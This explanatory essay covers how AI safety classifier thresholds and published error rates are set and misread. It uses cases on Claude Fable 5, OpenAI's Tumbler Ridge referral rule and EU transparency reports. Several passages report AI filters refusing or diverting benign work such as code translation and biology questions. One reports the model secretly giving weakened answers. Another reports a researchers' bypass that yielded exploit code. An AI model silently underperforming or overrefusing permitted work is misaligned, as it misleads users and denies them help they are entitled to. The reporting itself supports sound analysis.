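If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter as tested is still better than no filter, but the higher threshold is better than either. A company that runs the filter as tested is acting as if a miss were between 400 and 11,700 times as bad as a false alarm, and its executives may never have seen either number. If engineers write in a technical report only that they "set the threshold at a false positive rate of 0.5%", they have decided for everyone else how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, without saying so.

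Choosing a threshold is easier than it looks because the same threshold can be best across a wide range of views about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Two executives can agree on a threshold even if one thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 10,000 times as bad.

### Where the ratio comes from

The number of needless refusals that are as bad as one missed dangerous conversation depends partly on facts and partly on values. Most dangerous conversations that get through don't lead to an attack. Suppose that one in 10,000 led to an attack that the filter would have prevented, and that people judged such an attack to be as bad as 100 million needless refusals. A miss would then be as bad as 10,000 needless refusals. Weapons experts can try to estimate how often a miss leads to an attack, though they might easily be wrong by a factor of ten.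 How many refusals are as bad as an attack is a value judgement, and testing the classifier doesn't help anyone make it.

The people who choose the ratio also don't bear the harm from both kinds of error. Refused users complain and cancel subscriptions, so a company notices its false alarms quickly, while the harm from a miss falls mostly on strangers. A company that counted only its own losses would probably set the threshold too high, at least until a miss became a scandal. Governments have roughly the opposite incentive, because voters will blame them for an attack but seldom for a chemistry student's refused question. Because neither is neutral, whoever sets the threshold has good reason to state the ratio openly.

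### Reviewers' time and attention

When a flag goes to a human reviewer instead of causing a refusal, a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of the reviewer's time. But reviewers have limited hours.

Suppose the company's reviewers have 100 hours for each million conversations, enough to read 1,200 flagged conversations at five minutes each. At the higher threshold, the filter flags about 1,085, so the reviewers can read them all and find 85 dangerous ones. At the tested threshold, which is more sensitive, it flags 5,095. If the reviewers pick 1,200 of those at random, they will find only about 22 dangerous ones, about a quarter as many, because they don't have time to read the rest. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first would prevent most of these misses.

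People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, even when they have time to check them. Axelsson feared this would happen to security officers. Researchers call it alarm fatigue.

Research on tornado warnings gives mixed evidence on whether frequent false alarms make warnings less effective. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false warnings, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which draws on surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states, found that the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict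 whether people there took protective action. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

Deaths are a more convincing outcome than survey answers, but Simmons and Sutter could not observe what people did when the warning came. Reviewers may be more prone to fatigue than the public, because a reviewer in the running example finds out within five minutes that nearly every flag is wrong, while a resident may never learn whether a tornado touched down elsewhere in the county. On the other hand, reading flags is the reviewer's job, which may make reviewers less likely to ignore them.

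### Making false alarms cheaper

A company can also change the consequences of an error. In a two-stage filter like Anthropic's, the only consequence of a first-stage false alarm is the computing needed for a second look.

Suppose the company uses the lower threshold for its first stage, which passes on 98 of the 100 dangerous conversations and about 40,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that a slower, better classifier then catches 99% of the dangerous conversations it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Together, the two stages catch 97 dangerous conversations and refuse about 2,000 harmless ones. The single filter caught 95 and refused 5,000, so the two-stage system does better on both counts, and the slower classifier processes only about 4% of the traffic.

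False alarms also do less harm if the user gets a less capable answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, and the dispute that followed was largely about how much harm a false alarm does.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved partners, mostly for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone could use Fable 5. Its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

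In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had "deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious" and they were stricter than ideal. They would sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. For biology and chemistry, the company chose to divert most requests, dangerous or not.

Fortune (2026) reported that, under a further restriction on help with developing advanced AI, the model would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user, and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic reversed it within days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said that invisible safeguards had let it ship quickly with very few false positives, but called them "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. An invisible false alarm does more harm than a visible one because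 a user who doesn't know about it can't rephrase the request, try another model or complain.

The visible filters annoyed people too. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable 5 on launch day to help rewrite salmon in the programming language Rust. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for analysing gene activity, and earlier Claude models had helped with similar projects. Fable 5's filter immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists translating code into more secure languages as a benign use that its cybersecurity filter should allow, so the program's biological subject may have triggered the biology filter instead.

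### The bypass and the export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the order came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

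Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, that the bypass was narrow, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying that standard across the industry would halt new releases. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

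Many security specialists agreed with the company about the ban. CyberScoop reported that dozens had signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable", and that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the security researcher Katie Moussouris had examined the bypass and found it easy, but still thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the method.

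The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the Commerce Department lifted them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the reported method. Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but did not say by how much.

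### The safety margin

Anthropic used the redeployment to explain its threshold. It sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier launch.

This describes the expected-cost rule. A request in the margin is unlikely to be harmful, but its probability of being harmful is still above the cut-off that Anthropic thinks appropriate for such a capable model. Anthropic did not give the cut-off or the ratio of costs used to set it.

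The margin also makes it harder to say what counts as a miss. Anthropic argued that the Amazon method had got requests through only in the margin, where the filter blocks things "out of an abundance of caution", and had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. On this view, the requests that got through weren't harmful. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. An official who hears only that researchers "bypassed the safeguards" can't tell whether the bypass gave attackers anything new.

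### Sessions, messages and tasks

"Less than 5% of sessions" includes correct flags as well as false ones, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also counts sessions, each of which may contain many messages.

Suppose every session has 20 messages and each message has the same independent chance q of being flagged by a filter. The share of sessions with at least one flag is 1 − (1 − q)²⁰. If that share is 5%, q is about 0.26%, or one message in 390. A company could report either 5% of sessions or 0.26% of messages for the same filter, and the first figure is almost 20 times the second. If flags cluster, so that a session with one flag tends to have several, the same 5% of sessions corresponds to more than 0.26% of messages.

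A third figure is the share of messages that the weaker model answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch unless the user changes it back. If the first flag is equally likely to come at any point in a 20-message session, and the user doesn't switch back, the weaker model answers on average just over half of that session's messages. Across all sessions, that is about 2.6% of messages, ten times the share that the filter flagged.

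If flags fell evenly on everyone, someone with ten sessions a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one switch each week. They don't fall evenly, as independent testers found when they ran Fable 5 in June. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results:

| Tester or test | What the filters did |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, ten tests of useful work | diverted about 8% of tasks |
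| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | stopped or diverted about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | stopped nearly 100% |

These percentages are consistent with Anthropic's 5%, because test questions are much more scientific than ordinary conversations. But they show that an average across all sessions is a poor guide to what a biologist will experience. An overall test score can be misleading in the same way. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank on that test fell from second to 94th.

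### What does a diverted request cost?

Anthropic considered Fable 5 capable enough to give attackers serious help in cyberattacks and in biology, which increases the harm from a miss. A false alarm does less harm when the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which is much better than a refusal. Both are reasons for a lower cut-off. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for the many users who never ask about biology.

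In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, Moussouris disputes how much harm each error does. She argues that defenders debug code every day, so a false alarm can delay the repair of a real flaw, which attackers may then find. She also argues that attackers can use other capable models, so blocking them on this one prevents less harm than it seems to. If she is right on either point, the cut-off should be higher. She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and waste computing power.

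Fallback also helps some users less than others. Developers who use the model through its programming interface get an outright refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology filter stops before the model writes anything.

The argument can't be settled with published numbers, because Anthropic hasn't said what share of its flags were correct and Moussouris gives no estimate of how much defensive work the filters delayed. But Anthropic's own evidence supports her on the July classifier. The company described the behaviour in the Amazon report as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" that many weaker models could do, then trained a classifier that blocks it but raises more false alarms. The misuse prevented is hard to accept as a justification for that. Training the classifier may well have been worthwhile to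 get the model back, in which case the government's reaction influenced the threshold more than the risk of an attack did.

In August, Anthropic announced that a retrained version of the biology filter had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Everyday health questions now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful content, but it gives no recall figure for either version. We therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more misses. Anthropic said it had again chosen a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in its next model, Fable 5.1, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

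### Tumbler Ridge

Some thresholds are rules that people apply after a classifier has run. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

Kulkarni (2026), in *OpenAI had banned account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter*, quotes OpenAI as saying that automated tools and human investigators had detected the shooter's account. A recall figure for the classifier would therefore have counted this case as a success. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, says that employees discussed whether to inform law enforcement. They decided against it. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio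 that a referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the activity did not appear to meet this standard.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. The company was slower to tell politicians. The provincial government says company representatives did not mention their concerns about the account at a previously arranged meeting with its officials the day after the attack.

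The fuller explanation came in a letter from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, to Evan Solomon, the federal minister for artificial intelligence. The attacker had opened a second account despite the ban, and OpenAI found it only after the RCMP published her name, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to strengthen its rules for contacting police and to set up a direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement. According to Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026), it also said it had already changed its practice in ways that would have sent the original account to the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later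 apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

The expected-cost rule makes it easy to argue for reporting more accounts. If failing to report a future killer is 10,000 times as bad as reporting a harmless person, the company should report anyone whose chance of carrying out an attack is above 1 in 10,000. "Imminent and credible" suggests a far higher probability.

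That calculation assumes that a report always prevents the attack. If police could stop only one attack in four, the benefit of reporting would be a quarter as large and the cut-off about four times as high, at 1 in 2,500. Unnecessary reports can also do more harm than the calculation allows for. They can bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing fiction or was in distress, and people who expect this may stop confiding in a chatbot that might have directed them to help. They also take up limited police time. If OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and one of those users went on to kill, reporting them all would give the police 9,999 other people to investigate, and officers would risk the same alarm fatigue as a company's own reviewers.

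The figure of 10,000 accounts is invented. Outsiders now know about the account that OpenAI should have reported, but not how many equally alarming accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Without that number, they can't tell how many needless reports a lower threshold would have produced.

The published wording of the rule doesn't help much either. O'Leary's letter, as quoted by The Canadian Press, still used the phrase "an imminent and credible risk" for when the company would contact police, which is the phrase OpenAI had used to explain why it did not report the account in 2025. OpenAI says it would now report the same conversations, so an official who compared only the wording would not have noticed that the threshold had moved.

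## What do regulators learn when the law requires error rates?

In most of the cases so far, the company chose which error rates to publish, if any. Two European Union laws limit that choice. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, requires figures on the accuracy of automated moderation. A temporary law on scanning private messages for child sexual abuse requires figures on false alarms. To comply, companies have calculated these figures in very different ways.

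### "Indicators of accuracy"

Under the DSA, a platform that moderates content automatically must regularly publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of its tools. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break these indicators down by official language. Platforms had no standard definitions to follow in their first reports. *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?* (Zornetta, 2024) compared the reports of 19 very large platforms and search engines. TikTok defined its error rate as the proportion of videos and ads it reinstated after an appeal, and its accuracy as the proportion that stayed down. X gave the share of all suspensions it had overturned, whether or not software had made the decision. Google had people check samples, while Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat described their systems in words.

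An error rate based on appeals depends heavily on how many people appeal. Suppose the company in the running example refused all 5,095 flagged conversations, and one in 100 of the wrongly refused users appealed and won. It would reverse 50 refusals, so it could report an error rate of about 1% even though 98% of its refusals were wrong.

Even a single company could use several measures at once. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, contains all of these:

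| Service | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 88% | correct decisions in a random sample of users' contributions |
| Search | about 99% | precision of the tools that detect spam pages |
| Ads | 0.17% | automated decisions that human reviewers later overturned |
| Shopping | under 0.05% | actions overturned on appeal, out of all actions |
| YouTube | 0.14–0.15% | views of rule-breaking videos, out of all views (second quarter) |

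The Shopping figure looks excellent because fewer than 0.07% of actions led to an appeal. Google upheld 71% of the appeals it closed. Neither percentage measures Shopping's error rate. The first counts unappealed mistakes as correct decisions, and the second covers only decisions that someone thought were worth appealing.

Google's figure for Maps is much more useful, because people checked a random sample. Google also gives a margin of error, from 81% to 92%, about what a sample of 130 contributions would produce. By language, accuracy ranged from 72% for Maltese to 94% for Greek and Norwegian. But the Maps figure still measures overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the mistakes were mostly misses or false alarms.

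### The 2025 templates

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) then standardised the reports by giving platforms a spreadsheet with separate rows for the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system. It has applied to data since 1 July 2025, and the first reports in this format were due in early 2026.

Davy, a former data scientist on the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the DSA requires the wrong metrics. It mostly requires counts of what a system did, such as removals and appeals, rather than measures that need a human judgement about whether the system was right, such as precision and recall. Davy traces this to the 2020 consultation, in which the Commission asked companies what their voluntary reports already contained and listed nearly the same items that later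 became compulsory.

Part of this criticism needs updating. Davy is right that the Commission's regulation "did not touch on metric definitions", but the regulation does require precision and recall for automated systems. Davy also says that Meta doesn't publish the precision of its enforcement, but Meta announced data on "global enforcement precision" for the first time in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Davy's objection to the law's scope still stands, because the new rows cover only automated tools, not human moderators' decisions.

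The instructions list the three measures but don't explain how to calculate them or which items to test them on. The instructions call for recall "for automatically removed content", which doesn't make sense taken literally, because calculating recall requires looking at content the system left up. A platform has to explain its choice of indicator in a free-text column, but it can choose almost any method.

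### Eight platforms, three numbers each

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) audited the first standardised reports from eight large social media platforms, covering the second half of 2025. Most platforms reported near-perfect figures, but Facebook reported recall of 52% and YouTube reported 0.15%.

The audit doesn't explain how YouTube's software could be 98.9% accurate and catch almost nothing. The base rate can explain it. Every wrong decision is either a miss or a false alarm, so if all three figures come from the same set of items, they determine what share of those items broke the rules:

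base rate = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The last column below applies this formula to the figures in the audit.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
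| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

For YouTube, the figures imply that about 10,800 of every million items broke the rules. The software caught 16 of them and wrongly flagged two or three harmless items. It was 98.92% accurate because nearly 99% of the items were harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would have been almost exactly as accurate.

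Facebook's 100% accuracy figure must be rounded, since its software misses 48% of harmful posts. If 1,000 posts in a million broke the rules, the software would catch 520, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22. That is about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, an accuracy of 99.95%, which rounds to 100%.

Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from one set of items. With 94% precision and 95% recall, there would be six false alarms and about five misses for every 94 correct flags. Even if the classifier never correctly cleared an item, it would be right about 90% of the time, but Snapchat reported 84% accuracy. The company may have averaged over several classifiers or countries, or measured accuracy on different material.

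The implied base rates also show why these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the platforms. X has higher precision and recall than Facebook, but its figures imply a test set in which three quarters of the items broke the rules. They also imply a false positive rate of about 0.6%, compared with roughly 0.02% or less for Facebook. If X's classifier kept the same recall and false positive rate on material in which only 1% of items broke the rules, its precision would fall from 99.8% to about 63%. Even this comparison may be unfair to X, because the two companies could have tested on very different material.

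### What a regulator still can't conclude

YouTube's recall of 0.15% might not mean that rule-breaking videos stay up. Google wrote in its earlier report that automated systems first detect the vast majority of the content YouTube acts on, and that people then review some of it. If YouTube counted only videos that software removed without human involvement, recall could be tiny even though moderators removed most of the rest. That explanation is uncertain, though, because YouTube's report claims much more fully automated moderation than its entries in the EU's database of moderation decisions show. YouTube also submitted ranges instead of single values, so the figures in the audit are probably summaries of those ranges.

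To judge any of these recall figures, a regulator would need to know how the platform looked for misses. If people labelled a random sample of everything on the site, the figure could be informative. If the platform counted only the misses that users later reported, the figure would be too high. The regulator would also want separate figures for different harms, because a classifier could catch nearly all spam and hardly any terrorist propaganda and still have high recall overall.

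The language breakdown was meant to reveal weaknesses in particular languages that an overall error rate can hide. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country figures can't replace language figures, because people in one country may post in several languages.

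It isn't always clear which decisions the figures describe. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the EU database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions there as involving no automation, although it apparently made them on the same day users posted the content. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but the database contains about 170,000.

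If the figures were reliable, a regulator could use them to estimate how many mistakes a platform makes. Facebook reported about 172 million actions of this kind in six months. If its 96% precision applied to all of them, about 6.9 million were mistakes. That estimate is much easier to weigh against users' freedom of expression than "96%", but it assumes that decisions involving people are wrong as often as those the software makes alone.

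### Error ratios for detecting child sexual abuse

EU privacy law restricts the scanning of private messages. Since 2021, a temporary exemption has let messaging and email services scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material and grooming (an adult approaching a child for sexual purposes). Companies that use the exemption must report the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" of their tools.

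The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the results from five companies. For 2024 they were:

| Company | Error ratio | What the company divided |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | 10 flags that reviewers didn't confirm, out of 1,834 flags |
| Yubo, a social app | 13% | flagged cases in which moderators took no action, out of all flagged cases |
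| Meta | 0.12% | about 1,800 reversals, out of 1.5 million items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | no reversals, out of no appeals |
| Microsoft | none | said it had too little data |

An official who ranked these companies by error rate would put Yubo last and LinkedIn first, even though LinkedIn's 0% is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. LinkedIn had scanned more than 24 million images and videos from the EU that year and identified one as abuse material. Its users may hardly ever share such material, or its tools may miss most of it, and an official can't tell which from an error ratio based on appeals.

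Google and Yubo both reported roughly the share of flags that were wrong, or one minus precision, but for very different tasks. Google's figure is for hash matching, which only detects copies of known images. Yubo's is for detecting grooming and new abuse material, where software has to classify content nobody has seen before. Yubo could therefore have a higher error ratio even if its engineers were better.

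Google's ratio was 1.14% in 2023 and has since halved, but the number of unconfirmed flags fell only from 18 to 10. Chance could explain much of a change that small.

Meta's ratio is low partly because most people didn't appeal. Users appealed against action on about 76,900 items in 2024, and Meta reversed about 1,800 of those decisions, or 2.3%. Those reversals are 0.12% of all 1.5 million items. Google received 216 appeals against account suspensions and reinstated 19 accounts, or 8.8%. Google's published ratio is between four and five times Meta's, and its share of successful appeals is nearly four times Meta's, but neither comparison shows that Google makes more mistakes. Google reinstated accounts while Meta mostly restored items, and people who lose an account may appeal for different reasons from people who lose a picture.

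The Commission says that its error ratios reflect only the technology and leave out the effect of human review. But Meta's and LinkedIn's figures depend on whether users appeal and whether the company agrees with them. None of the five companies gave a separate error rate for each technology, and none of the ratios covers misses.

In November 2024, the Commission had published a standard reporting form (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916*). The companies didn't use it, arguing that it had arrived too late in the reporting period. A common form should make the next comparison easier, but only if it requires every company to calculate error rates with the same numerator and denominator.

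### What "87% accuracy" means for grooming

The same report says that Yubo's "accuracy rate" for detecting grooming in text reached 87%, and explains that moderators confirmed 87 of 100 suspected cases the software flagged. This is precision, and Yubo's 13% error ratio is the share of flagged cases that moderators did not confirm.

In the next sentence, the report says that research shows machine learning can detect grooming with "an accuracy of 92%". A footnote explains that this time accuracy means the overall share of correct predictions. This percentage can't be compared with Yubo's, but a reader who missed the footnote would conclude that the best research tools were five points better. If a tool with 92% overall accuracy in real use scanned a million conversations, it would misjudge 80,000 of them. If only 100 involved grooming, nearly all of those mistakes would be false alarms, and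 only about one flag in 800 could be right even if the tool caught every case.

The report also confuses precision with the false positive rate in a third percentage. Thorn, a child-protection organisation that makes detection software, says its classifier for abuse images can be set to 99% precision. The Commission writes that this means "a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only at a particular base rate. If the classifier caught 90% of abuse images, about one in ten of the test images would have to be abuse images for both figures to hold.

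Abuse material is much rarer in real traffic. Microsoft told the Commission that it scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or 0.00027%. A classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of those items. Even if it caught all 26,000, only about one flag in 370 would be right. Microsoft probably missed some material, but even if the true number were ten times as high, only about one flag in 38 would be right. A legislator who applied the 99% precision to this traffic would expect about 260 wrong flags alongside the 26,000 correct ones, rather than 9.6 million.

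### One in 50 billion

The smallest number in the report is the most likely to mislead. The Commission concludes that the false positive rate is "as low as 1 in 50 billion for some tools". That figure comes from 2019 testimony to a US congressional committee about Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used program for hash matching. Because it describes hash matching, it does not apply to classifiers that look for new images or grooming.

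The one-in-50-billion figure for PhotoDNA also isn't the share of its flags that are wrong. If it is the chance that an unrelated file matches something on the list by accident, Microsoft should expect about 0.2 accidental matches in 9.6 billion files. Yet the company reported reversing decisions about 34 items, and reviewers didn't confirm ten of the flags from Google's hash matching. The report doesn't explain these cases. One possibility is that the software correctly matched a picture that should never have been on the list. Accurate matching can't correct that kind of mistake, but Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn all told the Commission that analysts review the fingerprints or the images behind them.

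The Commission needed these numbers because it had to assess whether scanning private messages was proportionate, weighing its benefit to children against its intrusion on everyone else. It found the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", but added that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". The second statement offers little reassurance, because the data could hardly have shown a problem. The evidence of benefit is also incomplete. The Commission says thousands of children were identified in the period, but many member states couldn't say which cases began with a company's report.

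When the Commission published its report in November 2025, the Parliament and the member states had still not adopted the permanent law it had proposed in 2022. The Commission said this law would address several of the shortcomings, partly through more standardised data and an independent centre to verify material. The centre could make precision figures more comparable, because the same people would decide what counts as a correct flag, but it couldn't measure recall from flagged material alone.

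### Duties for AI models

The EU's AI Act extends accuracy reporting beyond online platforms. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare that level, with the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) examines this requirement together with the act's transparency rules. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it doesn't automatically include a chatbot's safety filter. Where the duty applies, the choice of metric will matter as much as it does under the DSA. The developer of the filter in the running example could truthfully declare an accuracy of 97.25% from the engineers' balanced test or 99.5% from real traffic, but a buyer couldn't tell from either figure that 98% of the filter's flags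 are wrong.

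## How well do officials, executives and the public understand error rates?

The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports on a survey that asked 101 British members of parliament three questions in the winter of 2021–22. Asked for the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, 52% correctly answered 25%. Only 16% correctly answered a question about a positive test for a virus.

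The virus question gave a false positive rate of one in 1,000 and defined this as the proportion of people without the virus who get a positive result. MPs were asked how likely they were to have the virus if they tested positive. The options were 99.9%, 99%, 1%, 0.01%, "not enough information to know" and "don't know".

Masters explains in *Behind the numbers* that calculating the chance that someone who tests positive has the virus requires the false negative rate and the share of people who have the virus, as well as the false positive rate. Suppose a test detects 80% of infections and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If one person in 20 has the virus, someone who tests positive has a 98% chance of having it. If one in 10,000 has it, the chance is about 7%.

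This is the classifier problem in a medical setting, with a positive test in place of a flag. The MPs had to work out precision from the false positive rate alone, and someone who answered 99.9% had subtracted that rate from 100%. In the running example, the same subtraction would suggest that 99.5% of the filter's flags are right and that only about 25 of the 5,095 flagged conversations are harmless, when about 5,000 are.

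The public also did badly. In a companion article of the same name, Masters reports that 2,001 British adults answered the same questions in December 2021. Only 25% got the coin question right, half the MPs' share, while 15% got the virus question right, only slightly below the MPs' share. Anyone picking at random from the five answers other than "don't know" would have been right 20% of the time.

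The sample of MPs was small, although Savanta's *Poll of MPs on statistical skills* (2022) describes it as representative by party and region. Some wrong answers may also have been more sensible than they look. COVID-19 was widespread that winter, so an MP who chose 99% with COVID-19 in mind could have been roughly right about a real test. But the question didn't say how common the virus was, and an MP who assumes a figure without noticing could do the same when judging a classifier for something far rarer.

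### Doctors

In the best-known version of the question, from 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 20 senior doctors, 20 junior doctors and 20 final-year medical students at four Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease if the test has a false positive rate of 5%.

Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 others test positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. (The question doesn't give the test's recall, so this assumes it is 100%.) Only 18% of those asked got it right, while 45% said 95%, according to *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015).

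Later studies of health professionals have mostly found the same thing. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 of them. In the 13 that reported how many people estimated the probability of disease correctly, the share ranged from 0% to 61%, and most wrong answers after a positive test were too high. Knowing the definitions wasn't enough, since 76% to 88% of doctors picked the right one for sensitivity, the medical word for recall, in the studies that offered a choice. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes the common mistake of giving the test's sensitivity as the probability that a patient who tests positive is ill. In the running example, that would mean reading 95% recall as 95% precision.

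### Base-rate neglect

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had offered an explanation a few years before the Harvard study. They argued that people judge how likely something is by how closely the evidence resembles a typical case, and give too little weight to how common such cases are, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

*Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* reprints one of their problems, about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and a court finds that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was blue is 41%, though the tempting answer is 80%. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so only 12 of the 29 cabs called blue would be blue.

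### Students of machine learning

Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, put the Harvard question to 98 people taking introductory machine-learning courses, with a classifier in place of the medical test. The classifier flags every photo of a lion and 5% of photos of other animals, and one photo in 1,000 shows a lion. Participants had to give the probability that a flagged photo shows a lion.

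The correct answer for this classifier is again about 2%. Although the students were taking a course on building classifiers, only 39% chose that answer from a list of seven, and 32% chose 95%, again the most common wrong answer. They did better than the Harvard doctors, perhaps partly because they could pick from a list.

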